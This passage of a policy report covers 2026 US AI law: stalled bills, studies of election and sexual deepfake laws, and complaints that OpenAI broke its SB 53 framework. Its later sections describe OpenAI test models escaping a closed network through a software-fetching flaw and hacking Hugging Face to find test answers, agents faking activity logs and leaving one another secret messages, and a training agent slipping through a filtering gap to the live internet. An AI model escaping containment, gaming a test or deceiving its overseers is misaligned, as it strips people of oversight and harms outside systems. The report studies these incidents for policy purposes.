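None of the bills has become law. Gold (2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*) considered the Senate talks the most likely route to legislation in 2026, but they had stalled by the end of September. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

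Democrats will control the House from January, and Trahan has already moved toward the states' position. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, Broadband Breakfast reported. Someone would have to decide which state laws qualify. The Massachusetts Senate's proposal, for example, requires an outside evaluation at least every 120 days, while the FRONTIER Act requires continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, but only for the very largest developers. Each is stricter in some respects, so a developer could argue in court that the state law is less protective than the federal one.

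## What has been measured since the laws took effect

Researchers have published one large study of how candidates use AI in states with and without election deepfake laws. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and its record so far consists mainly of published frameworks, complaints that OpenAI violated its own framework, and a serious incident that California officials say the company did not have to report.

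### AI content in election campaigns

Gueorguieva and colleagues listed 12,977 candidates who ran for federal, state or city office between 2023 and 2025. They gathered text and images from campaign websites, emails and posts on X, and found enough material to score AI use for 7,144 of the candidates. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check the text and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to check the images. The tools flagged AI use in 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images.

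Almost no campaigns disclosed their use of AI. One website had a notice that it contained AI-generated content. Two of the researchers checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images and found that neither the candidate nor the platform had labeled any of them.

The image detector makes mistakes, which weakens the evidence from the missing labels. The researchers tested it on 340 images that an earlier study had classed as either AI-generated or real, half in each group. It wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 real images, or 5.2% of all 340. At that rate, it would flag about 10% of a set of campaign images that contained no AI-generated images, more than the 6.1% the researchers found. The detector must therefore have a lower false alarm rate on campaign images, but many of the 505 posts may still show ordinary photographs that need no label.

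The researchers estimated the effect of state laws using two-way fixed effects. This method measures how much AI use changed among a state's candidates once its law applied, then subtracts the change over the same years in states whose rules stayed the same. Simply comparing states with and without these laws could mislead, because states that pass them may already differ from their neighbours and AI use is rising in most places anyway. If AI content rose from 5% to 8% in a state with a new law and from 5% to 9% elsewhere, the method would associate the law with a reduction of one percentage point, because AI content rose by three points in that state and four elsewhere. The researchers also adjusted for party, incumbency, funding, special elections and the partisan lean of the district.

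The table shows the results on the study's transformed scale, where a negative number means less AI content under a law. The last column gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Races | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| City | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

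The study found no overall association between the laws and AI use. Federal candidates used slightly less AI content under a state law, but that result is fragile. All but 18 of the 956 federal candidates within the study's scope ran in 2024, so most states have no federal candidates from before their law to compare with those after it. The estimate must therefore depend largely on a few special elections. The estimate for state races is nearly as large, so the data do not show that the laws work better in federal races. Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that the difference does not show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

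Another model in the same paper, which relies more on differences between states, gives the opposite result. It estimates about 6% more AI content among candidates under disclosure laws and 15% more among those under prohibitions. Some of the study's legal dates are also imprecise. It lists California's AB 2839 as enacted on 1 January 2024, more than eight months before Newsom signed it.

Even a precise estimate of zero would not show that the laws had failed. Most of them cover only deceptive content, while the study counts all AI content, including a chatbot-written biography or an obviously artificial picture of an eagle, so a campaign could obey its state's law and still get a high score. Most of the laws also apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, whereas the X posts go back five months. The researchers left out video, which the first Texas law was written to cover,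 and looked only at candidates' own material, not at fakes spread by opponents' supporters or anonymous users. They did not try to judge legal compliance, because that would have required deciding whether each item was deceptive.

The study cites an experiment by Matthew Dempsey in which voters who saw an AI disclosure rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. This is a reason to doubt that campaigns will label their material voluntarily, since an honest label may lose them votes and they risk little by omitting it unless somebody checks.

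Few people seem to be checking whether campaigns comply with the election deepfake laws. Gueorguieva and colleagues note a lack of litigation under these laws, which leaves their scope untested, and add that election boards often lack the technical capacity to monitor campaigns. The cases that did reach court, such as those of the Babylon Bee and Christopher Kohls, were attempts to overturn the laws. The Wesleyan Media Project, whose figures the study cites, counted nearly $80 million spent on broadcasting AI advertisements in the 2026 election cycle, so the lack of cases is not due to a shortage of AI in politics. Most of those advertisements may be lawful, but possibly some are not and no official or opponent has wanted to bring a case that would end after the vote.

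### Sexual deepfakes after a federal law

The best evidence on sexual deepfakes concerns a federal law, the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down after losing a service provider.

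Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They named only 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the other two. They compared each section devoted to fakes with a "synthetic control", a combination of other pornographic sections of the same site, weighted to closely match the fakes section's activity before the House vote. They estimated the effect from the gap that opened between the two after the vote.

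Activity rose on all three sites. The first site's fakes section gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week relative to its synthetic control. On the second site, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by 103 a week, while those tagged as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly. A 4chan board for requests gained almost 3,300 posts a week. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there, and 86% asked someone to make a sexual fake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

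Users who moved from MrDeepfakes cannot easily account for all of this. That site averaged about 130 posts a week (48,734 in about seven years), far fewer than the first site alone gained. But better image generators might have caused the rise, and the comparison sections cannot rule this out because they contain mostly ordinary pornography. On the first site, the rise also began in March, before the House vote. The study therefore gives no sign that the act deterred people, but it cannot establish that the act and the shutdown made matters worse, although some of its wording implies that they did.

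The study offers little evidence about state laws because 48 states already had some law on intimate image abuse by 2023, and researchers cannot tell which state an anonymous contributor lives in. Minnesota's ban on nudification technology was in force too briefly for anyone to measure its effect.

States have at least begun to act against a large company. After Grok produced many sexualised images, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing them (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). The investigation was still open in February 2026, when Bonta was also building an AI oversight programme in his office (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). xAI said that it blocks such images where they are illegal.

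### OpenAI's promises under SB 53

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required.

OpenAI's framework called for special protections to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities if it posed a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had rated the model as high risk, but replied that the protections were required only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with the model, according to Fortune.

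A court could reasonably side with either party. SB 53 does not require precise commitments, so a company may benefit from writing its own vaguely. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

In May 2026 OpenAI published a document for the law, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in all four categories and assigning it to one of three risk tiers in each. Each tier has different precautions.

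Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for the models that followed: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project now alleges at least three violations in 2026, and the maximum penalty for three would be $3 million.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" that it complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. This complaint is easier to check than the first, because anyone can search a safety report for four headings. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but the summary of risk assessments that SB 53 requires at release should still cover loss of control.

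OpenAI has two frameworks. It describes the older one, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires. If only the newer one counts as the company's framework under SB 53, the state may be unable to enforce the stricter promises in the older one.

No penalty over either complaint has become public. Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the first one, Fortune reported.

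Few independent assessments of the frameworks exist. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, publishes a safety index of nine leading companies. In the latest edition, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The index does not measure compliance with SB 53, which allows companies to weaken their frameworks, but it suggests that the duty to follow a framework has not stopped companies from lowering their own standards.

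### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models were meant to stay in a closed part of the company's network. They found a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

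Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Losing control of a model meets that threshold only if someone is hurt.

But a developer can be required to report that a model deceived it even if no one was injured. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reported that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, although KQED describes the law as excluding that kind of evaluation. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report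 the faked logs, even if the break-in was exempt. The argument would depend on whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law does not explain how to measure that increase.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That limit is sensible for a stolen password, but less so for an attack that a company's own models carried out without its knowledge.

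Scott Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, since the bill did not require an injury before such unrequested behaviour had to be reported. It is much less clear whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued it would have started work on mandatory audits and measures against loss of control, but companies might still have overlooked the same flaw.

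The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to release them and to let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Under OpenAI's terms, the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed unauthorised access by their models, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

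Other states had to ask OpenAI for information, and a coalition of 15 demanded an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In its letter, the coalition complained that OpenAI had not confirmed that its testing environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta also opened an investigation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, mentions his interest in consumer protection, data security and privacy law, and a binding 2025 agreement in which OpenAI made security commitments to the state. California may therefore have more power over the incident through older laws and that agreement than through SB 53.

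In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The escape of 20 September

A month later, on 20 September, another OpenAI model reached a public chatbot service during a training task in which it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. The agent had found a gap in the network's filtering, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. It admitted that in its safety case, the written argument for why the work was safe, it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

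*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described the pause alongside separate incidents in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites. One agent found already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. But OpenAI attributed the pause to the 20 September escape in its own report, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) explained.

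OpenAI probably did not have to report the escape to California. The provision on loss of control does not apply because nobody is known to have been hurt. The provision on deception comes closer, because the escape happened during a training run and not a test designed to provoke deceit. OpenAI's decision to halt its most advanced work would also help show that the risk was serious. But the law requires deception, and an agent that slips through a gap in a filter has not necessarily deceived anyone.

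It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the escape anyway. California takes both incident reports and companies' summaries of the risks from their internal use of models through a confidential channel, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state has published no count of either, and its first annual summary is not due until 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies have had no reportable incidents, failed to report them, or reported them in confidence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

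### Carnegie's list of gaps

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the law's implementation in November 2026. Several of them had helped develop the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53, but they still regard basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive.

They want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The summer's events suggest that it doesn't. They also want more capacity to evaluate models independently, because the state can't verify a company's claims if only the company can test its models. They are also concerned about AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow too fast for yearly reviews and summaries to keep up.

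Some of these gaps will extend to New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027, when those states' laws take effect with a definition of a reportable incident copied from California's. If a model escapes in January as OpenAI's did in September, and nobody is hurt, its developer will probably not have to report the escape to those states either.
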